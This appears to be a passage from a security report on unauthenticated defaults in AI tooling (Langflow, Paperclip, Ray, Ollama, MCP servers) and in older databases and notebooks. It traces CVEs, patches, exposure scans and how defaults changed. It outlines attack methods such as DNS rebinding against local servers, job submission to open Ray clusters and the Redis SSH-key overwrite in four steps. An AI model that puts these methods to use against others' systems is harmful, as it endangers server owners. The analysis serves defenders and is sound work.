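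If Langflow had required a login by default from the start, the patch for CVE-2025-3248 would have worked for everyone who installed it, including owners who had not changed any settings. The login requirement would not have prevented the vulnerability itself, because the vulnerable endpoint never checked for a login.

It would not have prevented CVE-2025-34291 either, because the attacker took over the session of someone who had already logged in. Stricter defaults for the cookie or for cross-site requests would have blocked that attack.

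Requiring a login would have helped most against CVE-2026-33017, though only on some servers. The attacker needed the identifier of a public flow. A stranger could create such a flow if automatic login was on, but otherwise had to find one that the owner had already shared, so requiring a login would have protected a server with no public flows from this attack. Sysdig's records suggest that this would have mattered in practice, because the early automated scans began by creating a flow. A company with a public chatbot would have remained exposed, because the chatbot's link contained the identifier.

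Blocking users from running their own code by default would come closest to addressing all three. Version 1.9 added a setting for this, and 1.10 added one that lets only superusers write custom components. The first is off by default, which is understandable because many people install Langflow to write components. A sandbox would let them keep doing so. Langflow can now run code in a small virtual machine, but the owner has to turn this on, and it covers only two of the components that can execute code.

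### Later Langflow flaws

Researchers kept finding flaws around public flows. CVE-2026-48519, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-243* (2026) dates to June 2026, also involves code sent to the public endpoint, and its listed fix is version 1.9.2. The April fix may have been incomplete, or the finder may have tested code from before that fix. The error trace in Corgea's *Langflow*, a copy of the report, supports the second explanation because it passes through the same functions as CVE-2026-33017. IBM lists another flaw, CVE-2026-13448, that also allows code to be run through the endpoint without a login. On 25 June, IBM disclosed a less serious flaw that let strangers read data from other people's builds or cancel them.

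Other flaws would have weakened even a server that required a login. OSV's *CVE-2026-21445* (2026) describes several endpoints that lacked a login check, which gave strangers access to users' conversations. In CVE-2026-34046, Langflow failed to check who owned a flow when automatic login was off. Any signed-in user could then read, change or delete another user's flows, including API keys stored in them, according to Corgea. AhnLab's *Langflow OSS Security Update Advisory* covers a group of flaws in versions up to 1.10.3, including ways to bypass authentication and a restriction that limited access to callers on the same machine.

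Langflow continued to tighten its defaults after the October release. Until version 1.13.2, owners could let outside services trigger flows through webhooks without a key. Langflow now requires a key even if an old settings file turns the check off, whereas its change to automatic login did not override existing settings. Services that don't send a key will stop working until their owners add one.

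### Paperclip

Paperclip, an open-source platform for running groups of agents as a "zero-human" company, had a similar problem. Its process adapter is designed to start a command on the server when an agent wakes up. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* that the security company Oasis Security disclosed three flaws on 4 August 2026, two of which let a stranger use this feature.

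CVE-2026-41679, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, affected servers that required a login. Anyone could register an account without confirming an email address, then approve their own request for a powerful API key. Only administrators could create a company directly, but the import function accepted this key. An attacker could import a company containing an agent whose process adapter was set to run a command of their choice, then wake the agent to run it.

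The other route affected Paperclip's local mode, which listens only on loopback and treats every caller as an administrator. An attacker could reach it through the developer's browser using DNS rebinding. The developer opened a page from a hostname the attacker controlled, and the attacker then made the original server unreachable. The browser retried the same hostname, this time at the loopback address. Because the name had not changed, the browser treated Paperclip as part of the attacker's website and let the page send it commands.

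The third flaw exposed agents' documentation and status through routes without access checks, but it did not let anyone run commands. Paperclip fixed all three. Importing a new company now requires administrator rights, and local mode checks the hostname in each request. As with Langflow, these fixes restrict who can reach the feature, but the process adapter still runs commands for those allowed to use it.

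Paperclip has the same pattern as Langflow, although two projects are too few to show how common it is. Its case also shows that requiring a login protects little if strangers can create their own accounts. Langflow, too, lets anyone register by default once the login is on, but a new account stays inactive until a superuser approves it.

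## Ray, Ollama and MCP servers: tools that leave access control to the network

Langflow had a login, but it was off by default for years. The open-source framework Ray relied on its operators' networks for access control and gained general token authentication only in November 2025. Ray runs Python programs across many machines, and organisations use it mainly for AI work such as training models and serving them to users. Anyscale leads its development and sells a hosted version.

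Ray runs on a group of machines called a cluster. The head node coordinates the work, and the other machines, called worker nodes, carry it out. Developers send programs to the cluster as jobs, through an interface that runs alongside Ray's web dashboard, or connect to it from their own computers. Ray is designed to run the code it receives. According to its security documentation, Ray does not distinguish between an experiment, a malware installation and a search through cloud storage, and anyone who can reach these services can run code on the cluster.

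### Why Anyscale disputed CVE-2023-48022

In 2023 the security company Bishop Fox reported that strangers could submit jobs to an exposed Ray cluster without a credential. Anyscale released Ray 2.8.1, which fixed two other flaws from the same report, but Bishop Fox noted that Ray still did not support authentication.

Anyscale explained its decision that November. Another recently reported flaw had let attackers use a malformed web address to run code through the dashboard. Anyscale accepted that this was a bug and fixed it, but argued that it gave attackers nothing new, because anyone who could send the dashboard a request could already tell it to run the same code. Anyscale placed Ray's trust boundary outside the cluster, so owners had to keep untrusted machines from connecting. It said the missing login was therefore "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug".

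Owners therefore had no patch to install. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks the CVE as disputed and includes the company's position. It lists versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, although later releases had no authentication either. Someone running a later release could check the record and wrongly conclude that they were safe.

Bishop Fox advised owners to put Ray on an isolated network and use a separate login server or a password-protected reverse proxy for access from outside. Ray's maintainers had given similar advice for years. An older version of Ray's documentation recommended a trusted network but acknowledged this was "not always feasible", and offered a password for Redis, the database Ray used internally.

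### The ShadowRay attacks

In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers were using the disputed behaviour to break into Ray clusters, a campaign it called ShadowRay. Oligo told TechTarget that many machines were vulnerable and that it had seen the same attackers and techniques in several organisations' systems.

Anyscale had previously called the behaviour "an expected behavior and a product feature", according to VentureBeat. It then released a tool that checks whether outsiders can connect to a cluster's internal ports. If they can, the owner gets a message to shut the cluster down immediately. The tool helped only owners who heard about it and ran it. Anyscale also pointed out that the clusters it hosted for customers were not affected, because they had authentication enabled. Those clusters had authentication more than a year before the open-source version did.

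A second wave followed in 2025. PT Security's *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* describes a botnet in which compromised clusters help infect others, and puts the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000. Censys' *March 28, 2024* (2024) listed 315 affected hosts. Ray's growth is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the two organisations probably counted different things.

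Neither figure is a count of compromised clusters. Censys also found a login page on 77% of its 315 hosts. Ray had no login page at the time, so these pages must have come from a proxy or other software on the same machines. Some of the clusters may have been password-protected.

### A web page that reached Ray on a laptop

Anyscale advised keeping untrusted machines away from Ray. CVE-2025-62593 let an attacker run commands on a developer's laptop without connecting to it from another machine. The developer only had to open a malicious page, or a page with a malicious advertisement, while Ray was running.

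Ray's maintainers had tried to block requests from web pages. Browsers send a line of text called the User-Agent, which normally begins with "Mozilla", and Ray refused any request whose User-Agent began that way. But Firefox and Safari let a page's code change this text, as web standards permit. The attacker combined this with DNS rebinding, which also worked against Paperclip, to make the browser treat the local Ray server as part of the attacker's website. The attack did not work in Chrome because Chrome did not allow the change.

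Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, replaced the User-Agent test with proper checks of where a browser request comes from. The OSV advisory *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) rates the flaw 9.4 out of 10 and attributes it to the developers' long-standing decision not to add authentication. Saglam's *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026), written for Anyscale, reports that CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 17 August 2026, nearly nine months after the fix, and gave US federal agencies three days to deal with it.

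The new checks covered requests that create or change something, but not requests that delete. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27482*, a malicious page that could reach the dashboard could still delete jobs or shut down Ray's model-serving component. Ray 2.54.0 fixed this. A required token would have stopped both attacks, because a page on another website cannot read or guess it. Saglam recommends tokens for this reason and describes isolation and authentication as complementary, a clear change from the company's position in 2023.

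### How token authentication became the default

Ray's token is a secret shared by every machine in the cluster and every program that connects to it. The table shows how Ray's developers introduced the token.

| Ray version | Release | What happens if the owner sets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.51 and earlier | up to November 2025 | No token authentication exists |
| 2.52 | November 2025 | Token authentication exists but is off |
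| 2.59 | 2 October 2026 | A script that starts its own local cluster creates and uses a token; a head node started by hand uses a token only if it finds one |
| 2.61 | not yet on PyPI | Every cluster requires a token, and a head node without one refuses to start |

The default is only partly in place, since the newest release on PyPI, the main download site for Python packages, is 2.60.1. In 2.59, Ray still starts a head node without authentication if no token exists, and logs a warning. The default therefore probably doesn't yet protect many of the clusters most at risk, because owners who build a cluster from several machines usually start its head node this way. From version 2.61, Ray will fail closed, and owners who want no authentication will have to set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled` on every machine and client.

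The developers are introducing authentication gradually because someone has to copy the token file to every machine in a cluster, and any machine without it cannot join. On a single machine, all programs running under the same user account can read the same file. In 2.59, a worker node ignores an available token unless the owner turns authentication on, so it can't join a protected head node even on the same computer. For 2.61, the developers changed Ray's cluster launcher to create and distribute the token automatically. Owners who start each machine themselves still have to copy it.

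The November 2025 release also led to a dispute about whether a default can be a vulnerability. VulnCheck published an advisory that assigned a CVE, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, to the decision to leave token authentication off by default. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) shows that the CVE was rejected or withdrawn on 2 December. IBM later assigned a CVE to Langflow's automatic login, and that one was not withdrawn, so the same kind of default can appear in one project's vulnerability alerts and be missing from another's.

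Most users probably don't have the new defaults yet. In early October, pepy.tech's *ray* page listed the eight most downloaded versions of the previous quarter, from 2.53.0 to 2.58.0, which together made up about 54% of downloads. All eight include the fix for CVE-2025-62593 but leave authentication off. The figures include downloads by automated build systems, so they are only a rough guide to what people run.

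Ray's optional token does not expire, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the owner adds encryption, so someone who can watch the network can copy it. Ray also cannot give one developer fewer rights than another. The maintainers still advise owners to keep clusters on a controlled network and treat the token as an additional layer of protection.

### Ollama

Ollama runs language models on a person's own computer. Agents and other programs send prompts to its server through an HTTP API. On an ordinary machine, the server listens on loopback at port 11434 by default, which is as restrictive as OpenClaw's default.

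The official container image listens on the wildcard address instead, as server software in containers generally does. Ollama's standard Docker command also publishes the port in the short form, which opens it to the network. People who run Ollama without a container often make a similar change, for example to use a model on a powerful desktop computer from a laptop. The usual advice is to set the server's address to 0.0.0.0.

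Through at least 2025, Ollama's server had no built-in login. An owner who wanted one had to put a reverse proxy in front of the server. Without a proxy or firewall, anyone who could connect could run the models on the owner's hardware, download more or delete the ones already there.

A stranger can usually do less with an open Ollama server than with an open Ray cluster. Some models on Ollama support tool use, but the server only returns the model's tool request to the program that sent the prompt, and that program decides whether to carry it out. The stranger could use the model in their own agent without being able to run commands on the owner's machine. The number of open servers whose models support tools is therefore a poor measure of how many would let an intruder run commands.

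Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports a September 2026 count of exposed AI servers in general. Researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints on the internet, and only 2% (about 740) had an HTTP authentication gate. The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone, because some software responds to ordinary web requests without a key but requires one to use a model.

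### What MCP requires

Anthropic published MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, in November 2024. An MCP server gives an agent a list of tools and runs them on request. These tools might search a database, fetch a web page or run a command.

MCP servers can communicate with agent software in two ways. With stdio, the local method, the agent software starts the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly. The server does not listen on any network, and the operating system controls which programs can communicate with it. With HTTP, the server is a web service that can run anywhere. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, argues that MCP's designers mainly had the local method in mind, and that HTTP support was added without defaults suited to its greater risk.

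The MCP specification describes how an HTTP server can use OAuth, a standard that lets a person log in and give a program a token with limited rights. But OAuth is optional, and a server may give its list of tools to callers who have not logged in. Padilla found no indication in the official libraries' documentation that servers on a network require authentication by default.

The specification is stricter about browsers. To prevent DNS rebinding, it requires HTTP servers to check the Origin header, which identifies the website behind a browser's request. The official Python and TypeScript libraries long left this protection off by default. New versions in December 2025 turned it on for local servers set up in the usual way. It protects a developer's laptop from malicious web pages, but it does not keep strangers out of a server on the internet, because a program that isn't a browser can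 send any Origin header or none.

### How Padilla found and tested MCP servers

Padilla, an independent researcher, looked for MCP servers on the internet four times between 15 and 24 July 2026. Unlike Ollama, MCP has no standard port, so scanning a single port would have missed most servers. Padilla instead gathered possible addresses from eleven sources, including public logs of encryption certificates, software registries, directories of MCP servers and the search engines Shodan and Censys.

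Each of the four searches returned up to 4,110 addresses. Padilla's program sent each address the message that opens an MCP session and counted it as a server only if it gave a valid reply. This confirmed 640 different servers across the four searches. Censys had estimated more than 21,000 MCP endpoints in May, so the sample may have included only about 3% of them.

Padilla then ran automated tests on 414 of the 640 servers. Some only examined the tool descriptions, while others called the tools with harmless input. Padilla checked the stronger results by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers. One server, for example, fetched any web address a caller supplied. When Padilla gave it the internal address where Amazon's cloud machines obtain their credentials, the reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an address that led nowhere. Padilla took this as evidence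 that the server could reach the credential service.

### How many servers were open

Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. Padilla sometimes describes these servers as unauthenticated, but many may have used a fixed token or an API key instead. The search of 21 July measured missing authentication more directly and found that 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential.

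The tests excluded servers that returned an authentication error to the opening message, which are the ones most likely to have a working login, so even the lower figure does not apply to MCP servers in general. However, some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess, so some servers that required a credential were open in practice.

Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without authentication. The count relied on names and descriptions such as `run_command`, so some tools may have been more restricted than they sounded. One server can also offer many such tools, so it is more useful to count the servers Padilla rated Critical, which Padilla describes as those with unauthenticated shell access. The last three searches found 17, 41 and 35 of these, or between 9% and 12% of the servers confirmed each time.

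An open server of this kind has much the same problem as an exposed Ray cluster. A stranger can run commands on it by calling the tool as its developer intended, without exploiting a coding error.

### Servers that disappeared within three days

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not respond as MCP servers on 24 July. Many were probably temporary. Developers can easily put a server on a hosting platform such as Vercel or Hugging Face, some of which restart or remove idle programs. Other servers may have been running on laptops that were switched off, and could have come back the next day.

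When a server vanishes, it is hard to tell whether patches are working, because the server may have been fixed, closed or moved to a new address with the same flaw. A researcher who wants to warn the owner may also no longer be able to find the server. Padilla reports that some developers fixed flaws within a day, while others did not reply for weeks or had abandoned their code while copies were still running.

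However, rapid turnover could help a new default spread. If many MCP servers last only days, new installations soon make up a large share of the total. A new library version that required authentication unless the developer turned it off could therefore soon be running on many servers, as long as developers adopted it.

The most dangerous servers seem to last longer. Only 9 of the 41 rated Critical (22%) had gone after three days, compared with 44% of the rest. The group is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Padilla suggests that these servers support agents in regular use. If so, a better default for new servers would do little for them, and their owners would have to install an update or change a setting.

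### The case for relying on the network

A project like Ray has good reasons to leave access control to the network, and one is simplicity. A cluster's machines exchange messages constantly, and a credential on every connection is one more thing that can break, as happened with the worker nodes in version 2.59. A private network protects all those connections at once without changes to the programs that use them.

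Another reason is that login code can have flaws. Attackers and defenders have studied firewalls, SSH and VPNs for decades, but they have paid very little attention to a new login in an AI tool. LiteLLM's key check contained a flaw that strangers could exploit, and its MCP connection accepted meaningless credentials. Blocking outside access to a server protects it from such mistakes.

Supporters can also argue that a login may make owners feel safe putting a cluster on the internet, even though Ray's token travels unencrypted by default and gives full control to anyone who copies it. Telling owners never to expose the cluster might be safer than offering weak authentication. Several database projects made similar arguments before mass attacks on their users.

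Ray is the strongest case for leaving access control to the network, because most clusters don't need to accept connections from the public. The ShadowRay attackers needed to reach the jobs interface, so owners who had isolated their clusters were protected. But this approach depends on owners configuring the network correctly, and tens of thousands may not have, even if the figure of 230,000 is several times too high. Although firewall software is well tested, each owner's rules are new and usually untested. Even a careful owner can get them wrong, for example because Docker tends to open ports past the host firewall.

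The browser attack on Ray is a more basic problem for the argument that access control can be left to the network. As with OpenClaw's control page, neither loopback nor a firewall could stop it. Network rules on the machine cannot easily distinguish a browser's request from a legitimate one by the same user, but a token can.

Leaving access control to the network works better when someone other than the individual owner enforces it. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, a platform for running AI systems, applies network isolation, authentication and user access controls to Ray clusters by default. A company with a team to run such a platform can reasonably treat Ray as an internal component, but someone who installs Ray on a single rented server has no such team.

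The argument justifies Ollama's loopback default, which needs no password as long as only the owner's programs use the server. It is much weaker for the container image, which removes the loopback protection without replacing it. Ollama could keep local use simple and still require a key whenever the server listens beyond loopback, as OpenClaw's gateway does.

The argument for leaving access control to the network applies to MCP only when servers use the local method. A developer who puts an MCP server on Vercel or Hugging Face gets a public web address, and often wants one so that agents elsewhere can connect. There may be no private network to rely on, and a firewall that blocked strangers by address could block the intended users too. Padilla recommends that the official libraries turn on OAuth by default for HTTP servers, so that developers have to switch it off deliberately. They could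 still leave a server open for good reason, such as when it offers only public information, but a server with a shell tool would no longer be open just because nobody had thought about it.

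## MongoDB, Redis, Jupyter and Elasticsearch: how older open-source projects changed their defaults

The databases MongoDB and Redis relied on the owner's network for protection years before Ray did. Elasticsearch, a search engine for large collections of documents and logs, offered a login only to paying customers. In Jupyter Notebook, which lets people write and run code in a web browser, the login was optional. Between 2014 and 2022, all four projects changed their default settings.

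| Project | Old default | New default | Version and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Listens on every address, no password | Listens only on loopback, no password | 2.6 (2014) for some packages, 3.6 (2017) for every build |
| Redis | Listens on every address, no password | Refuses outside connections until the owner sets a password or an address | 3.2 (2016) |
| Jupyter Notebook | Listens on loopback, no login | Requires a random token | 4.3 (2016) |
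| Elasticsearch | No login in the free edition | Requires a generated password and encrypts connections | 8.0 (2022) |

### MongoDB and the ransom attacks

A MongoDB server used to accept connections by default on every network address its machine had, without a password. Its developers probably chose this because MongoDB often runs on several machines that have to reach one another.

Users objected early to MongoDB's default of listening on all network interfaces. On the project's public issue tracker, Nakano pointed out that anyone in the world could reach a new server and asked whether it could listen only on loopback. Shtylman's *mongodb 10gen debian package listens on all interfaces by default* made the same complaint about the Debian Linux package. According to Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid!*, that complaint dates to February 2012, and MongoDB took a little over two years to act on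 it.

From version 2.6, released in April 2014, the official MongoDB packages for the Debian and Red Hat families of Linux limited the server to loopback. People who installed MongoDB in other ways still got the old default. The limit was only a line in the configuration file, next to a comment with instructions to disable it to listen on all addresses.

The change did not reduce the number of open servers at first. Shodan found nearly 30,000 MongoDB servers without authentication in July 2015. Its *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* reported at least 35,000 that December, and the most common version among them was 3.0.7, which was released after the change. The owners of those servers had presumably disabled the line, installed MongoDB some other way, or upgraded and kept an old configuration file.

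At the end of 2016, attackers began connecting to open MongoDB databases on a large scale, erasing the contents and leaving notes that demanded payment in bitcoin. The attackers claimed to have kept a copy, but Victor Gevers, a researcher who helped victims, found that they had deleted the data without copying it, so paying would not bring it back. SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks* reports that the attacks hit more than 33,000 databases within weeks.

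Attackers soon moved on to other products. In January 2017, Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* reported the results of the security company's internet scan.

| Database | Servers found | Share held to ransom |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | about 56,000 | 50% |
| Elasticsearch | about 18,000 | 58% |
| CouchDB | about 4,500 | 10% |

A second wave of attacks hit MongoDB databases at the end of that summer. By 2 September, three new groups had ransacked over 26,000 databases in less than a week, and one group claimed more than 22,000 of them. Some owners lost their data several times because they restored it without blocking public access to the database.

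MongoDB had already made its next change before this second wave, although SecurityWeek presents it as a response. According to a user summary dated 17 May 2017 in MongoDB's issue tracker entry, *Bind to localhost by default*, development version 3.5.7 listened only on loopback and the next production release, 3.6, would do the same. Version 3.6 did not come out until the end of the year, so owners who used only production releases did not have the new default when the second wave began.

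MongoDB 3.6 moved the loopback limit from the configuration file into the server program. Disabling the address line in the configuration file had been the easiest way to remove the limit, but a server with no listening address there now stays on loopback. To accept outside connections, the owner has to name an address or use a new option, `--bind_ip_all`. The change made the old comment in the configuration file wrong, and MongoDB corrected it only after three releases of 3.6.

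After an upgrade, programs on other machines could no longer connect to a MongoDB server whose owner had relied on the old default. They got an error such as "Connection refused", and the explanation appeared only in a startup warning on the server. The change also disrupted MongoDB's own testing, because most of its tests ran several servers on one machine that contacted each other through the machine's public address. According to MongoDB's *Make JSTests use the localhost network interface*, the developers had to add the setting 0.0.0.0 in many places to keep those tests running.

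MongoDB still did not require a password. According to TNW's *MongoDB 3.6 comes hardened against database ransomware by default* (2017), Eliot Horowitz, the company's chief technology officer, said that if owners turned networking on without authentication, "we can't help you at that point". He hoped that having to turn networking on would make them think. The server could have refused to listen beyond loopback until the owner set a password, as OpenClaw's gateway later did. Instead, the release notes explained how to make the server listen on more addresses, and someone asked MongoDB to add a warning there to turn on authentication first.

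The new default therefore works well when the database and the application run on the same machine. A database spread over several machines cannot use it, and once the owner opens that database to the network, version 3.6 protects it no better than version 2.4 did.

### Redis and protected mode

Redis keeps data in memory so that other programs can fetch it quickly. In November 2015 its creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo (known as antirez), wrote in a post about the project's security model that "it's totally insecure to let untrusted clients access the system". Owners had to protect Redis from outside access themselves. Sanfilippo estimated that 99.99% of uses were inside protected environments, and he did not want to make the software more complex for the rest.

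Redis's creator, antirez, also wanted newcomers to be able to use it within minutes. Someone who started Redis without a configuration file immediately had a working server that other machines could use. In a later talk, *An Overview of Redis Security*, he gave listening on every address as an example of putting this convenience before security.

The 2015 post included an attack on his own laptop, to show how much a stranger could do with an open Redis server.

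1. From another computer, he connected to Redis on the laptop, which did not ask for a password.
2. He created a new key for SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a machine remotely, and stored the public half in Redis as if it were ordinary data.
3. He used a Redis command to change where the database saved its backup file, so that the file would replace the laptop's list of permitted login keys.
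4. He told Redis to save. Most of the file was unreadable to the SSH server, which skipped those parts and accepted the key.

He could then log in and run commands on the laptop. The attack took about five seconds and used only intended Redis features, so there was no coding error to patch.

Attackers around the world copied the method within days. He altered some of the published commands to make copying harder, but by then there were, in his words, "tons of compromised servers". *3 Critical Points about Security* (Haber, 2015), written for the company behind Redis, argued that the post only triggered the breaches and that the conditions for them had existed long before. A count by the company BinaryEdge supports this. It had found 35,330 Redis servers without authentication in August, three months before the post (SiliconANGLE, *Configuration problems leaking Big Data all over the Web*,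 2015).

Redis already had a partial remedy like MongoDB's. A line in the example configuration file limited the server to loopback, but a server started without a file still listened on all network interfaces. In the post, antirez admitted that this was not very effective, because most users who knew little about security would delete the line and restart when they found that other machines could not connect.

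His answer was protected mode, which arrived in version 3.2 in 2016. If the owner has neither set a password nor chosen a listening address, Redis refuses to carry out any command from a connection outside the machine. Deleting the line from the example file no longer opens the server, because that leaves Redis without a chosen address.

Redis still accepts the outside connection long enough to send an error message with the reason for the refusal and four ways to allow connections, including setting a password. A developer therefore sees the reason on the machine where the problem occurs, whereas a MongoDB user sees only a failed connection. However, three of the four remedies let outsiders in without a password, and according to the message, any one of the four is enough.

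Redis' newsletter *Edition 61* described protected mode as a compromise that required "twice the effort" to expose a server. This was true for an owner who deleted the line that set the listening address. But an owner who changed the address to 0.0.0.0 could expose the server with a single edit, because Redis treated that setting as deliberate and refused no connections.

Redis left protected mode out of older versions because it would have broken existing installations. Owners who stayed on an old version and installed only its bug fixes never received protected mode.

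The official Redis container image is another exception. It turns protected mode off because that mode would refuse legitimate applications, which usually connect from another container rather than through loopback. If the owner publishes the port in Docker's short form and sets no password, anyone who can reach the machine can use the database.

Redis also had to deal with attacks from web pages, as OpenClaw and Ray later did. A malicious page could make the browser send a web form to Redis on the same machine. Redis read the request line by line, rejected the lines it did not recognize and ran any Redis commands the attacker had placed in the form. The developers fixed this by making Redis close the connection when it receives either of two words found at the start of such requests. They did not need to add a login because real Redis programs never send those words.

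### Jupyter's token

A Jupyter server runs whatever code its user types, so anyone who can access it can run commands on the machine. Before version 4.3, Jupyter Notebook listened only on loopback by default but did not require a login. That left it open to other people with accounts on the same computer, and to anyone who could reach it over the network if the owner changed the address it listened on.

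Jupyter's *Security release* (2016) announced versions 4.3.0 and 4.3.1 that December. From 4.3, the server generates a random token each time it starts and prints a web address containing the token. The change came just before the ransom attacks on databases and did not follow a mass attack on Jupyter.

Most users never have to type the token, because Jupyter normally opens the browser itself and, according to its changelog, uses the token automatically when it does. Someone who prefers a different browser can click on the printed address or copy it, and `jupyter notebook list` shows the address again if they lose it. Each start produces a new token, so an address pasted into a public forum stops working after a restart.

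The token adds so little work because the person who starts a notebook server is usually the one who uses it, and can see the terminal where the token appears. Requiring a secret is harder for a database, because its clients are mostly programs on other machines and someone has to give the secret to each of them. The same difficulty slowed Ray's move to a required token.

Jupyter had a similar problem with programs that connected to it without opening a browser. In *How Do You Disable Authentication* (10 December 2016), Necromuralist wrote that the token had broken a tool for using notebooks inside the text editor Emacs. They had gone back to an older version of Jupyter and wanted to know how to turn the login off. In *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (2022), Karl, Musch and colleagues found a popular answer to the same question on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, on a page with over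 80,000 views. The answer explained how to remove the password completely, after warning that this was "very unsafe".

### Elasticsearch and paid security

Elasticsearch had listened only on loopback by default since version 2.0 in 2015. Elastic, the company that develops it, sold login, user permissions and encryption as part of a paid subscription. Users of the free edition who wanted to reach Elasticsearch from another machine had to open it to the network and then protect it with a firewall or a reverse proxy. Many left it unprotected. Rapid7's scan found that a larger share of Elasticsearch servers than of MongoDB servers had been held to ransom.

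Elastic could not make new servers require a login by default while logins were a paid feature, because users of the free edition would have had to buy a licence to use them. It made the feature free in May 2019 with versions 6.8 and 7.1, more than two years after the first attacks, but owners still had to turn it on.

Elastic turned security on by default in version 8.0, released in February 2022. Elastic had taken less time to make security free than it then took to change the default. It wrote in its announcement of a test version of 8.0 that security had been free "for many years", although it had been free for less than three.

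The later delay was probably due more to the difficulty of setup. Elasticsearch servers usually work together in a cluster, and each needs certificates to encrypt its connections and verify the other servers. Owners previously had to generate the certificates and edit configuration files on every machine. Elastic wrote that it had spent a year simplifying these steps. If it had required the old procedure by default in 2019, many people would have had trouble starting a cluster.

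Elasticsearch 8.0 sets up security when it starts for the first time. It generates a password for the administrator, creates the certificates and prints an enrollment token, a short-lived code for adding another machine. The owner only has to copy this line of text to each new machine, which uses it to collect the security settings it needs. Elastic's release notes describe the same method for connecting Kibana, the web interface to Elasticsearch.

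Elastic had a good reason to generate a password the first time Elasticsearch starts. Its *Getting started with security enabled by default in three easy steps* (2021) describes people who build a trial system on a local network with sample data and leave security for later. The trial succeeds, real users and data arrive, and nobody goes back to add the login. A password generated on the first day is already in place by then.

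Existing programs that connected without a password stopped working after an upgrade, and others rejected the new certificates because they did not recognise the issuer. Pulse's *Elasticsearch 8.x Breaking Changes and Cluster Issues*, a support company's guide, lists these errors and possible fixes, including turning security off, which it does not recommend.

### Measured and assumed falls in exposure

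The clearest fall is in the number of MongoDB servers without a password. The search engine Shodan counted at least 35,000 in December 2015. Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, used Shodan about ten years later and found some 3,100, a drop of around 90%. The two searches may have used different tests. Other counts in 2015 ranged from 30,000, also from Shodan, to more than 40,000 in February, which *SoK* (2016), a survey of network protocols, reports. Such differences are too small to explain a fall of more than 30,000.

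However, MongoDB's new default may not be the main cause. Morag found over 200,000 MongoDB servers visible from the internet. A server that listens only on loopback would not be visible, so their owners, or whoever wrote their setup files, had opened them to the network. Nearly all of these servers had some access control, which MongoDB has never required by default. Many owners probably added a password because they had read about the ransom attacks or been victims themselves. Hosting companies may also have improved their guides and firewalls.

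The loopback default may have protected installations that Morag's count could not include. If someone installed MongoDB for use on one machine and kept the default address, outside scans cannot detect it. Under the old default, some of these installations would have been open to everyone.

There is better evidence of the new default's effect for Redis. A few months after version 3.2 came out, antirez searched Shodan and found 8,786 Redis servers. Of these, 2,426 returned protected mode's error message. Their owners had set neither a password nor a bind address and had no firewall, so a stranger could have taken over these servers under the old default. He found only three open servers running version 3.2.

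That is an impressive result, but the other 6,357 servers he found, about 72%, presumably ran older versions without protected mode. The search was also early, so owners who needed outside connections had had only a few months to learn how to turn the protection off.

The total number of open Redis servers does not seem to have fallen since. In October 2025, Wiz counted about 330,000 Redis servers on the internet, about 60,000 of them without authentication. Ten years earlier, BinaryEdge had counted 35,330 open servers, though it used a different method. Far more people run Redis now, so the share of open servers may well have dropped. The official container image is a likely reason the number has not fallen, because it has neither a password nor protected mode, and Wiz found that 57% of cloud environments install Redis from container images. According to the documentation, Redis's developers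 expected protected mode to reduce incidents, but these figures don't show that it did outside the installations antirez counted.

Jupyter's results come from a scan that Karl and colleagues, from TU Braunschweig and Google, ran on 3 June 2021. In about 22 hours, they searched almost all IPv4 addresses for 18 products that can let visitors run code or control a database. They tested whether each server offered those functions without a login, using only requests that would not change anything. The table shows the results for six of the products.

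| Product | Default in 2021 | Servers found | Open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupyter Notebook | Login since 2016 | 9,549 | 313 (3.3%) |
| Jenkins | Login since 2016 | 2,440 | 80 (3.3%) |
| Zeppelin | No login | 1,033 | 82 (7.9%) |
| Nomad | No login | 1,231 | 729 (59.2%) |
| Hadoop | No login | 923 | 556 (60.2%) |
| Docker's control interface | No login | 893 | 657 (73.6%) |

Products with a login by default did much better than Hadoop, which stores and processes large datasets and never changed its default. But Hadoop and Jupyter have different users, who probably expose them for different reasons. Zeppelin is a fairer comparison for Jupyter because both are notebook programs. The difference between those two is much smaller, though still more than twofold, which suggests that many Zeppelin owners had added a login themselves.

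The scan does not include a count of open Jupyter servers from before December 2016, so it can't show whether the number fell. Most of the servers it found open five years later ran old software, but it was slightly newer than the version that introduced the token. Their owners must have turned the login off, perhaps with the help of that Stack Overflow answer.

A fall in ransom attacks on Elasticsearch after version 8.0 is expected but unconfirmed. The 2017 ransom figures predate that release, and a more recent study combines several products. *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers tracked 65,907 exposed database systems, including MongoDB, MySQL and Elasticsearch, between May 2021 and May 2026. Ransom attacks had hit 30,515 of them, or 46%. These totals don't separate the years before version 8.0 from the years after.

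### Old installations and copied settings

A new default reaches an existing server only if the owner upgrades, and many owners of open servers don't. Karl and colleagues checked the 4,221 open servers in their study every three hours for four weeks. By the end, more than half were still open, 1,823 had gone offline or behind a firewall, and only 139 had stayed online and gained a login. Only 101 had changed to a different version of the software.

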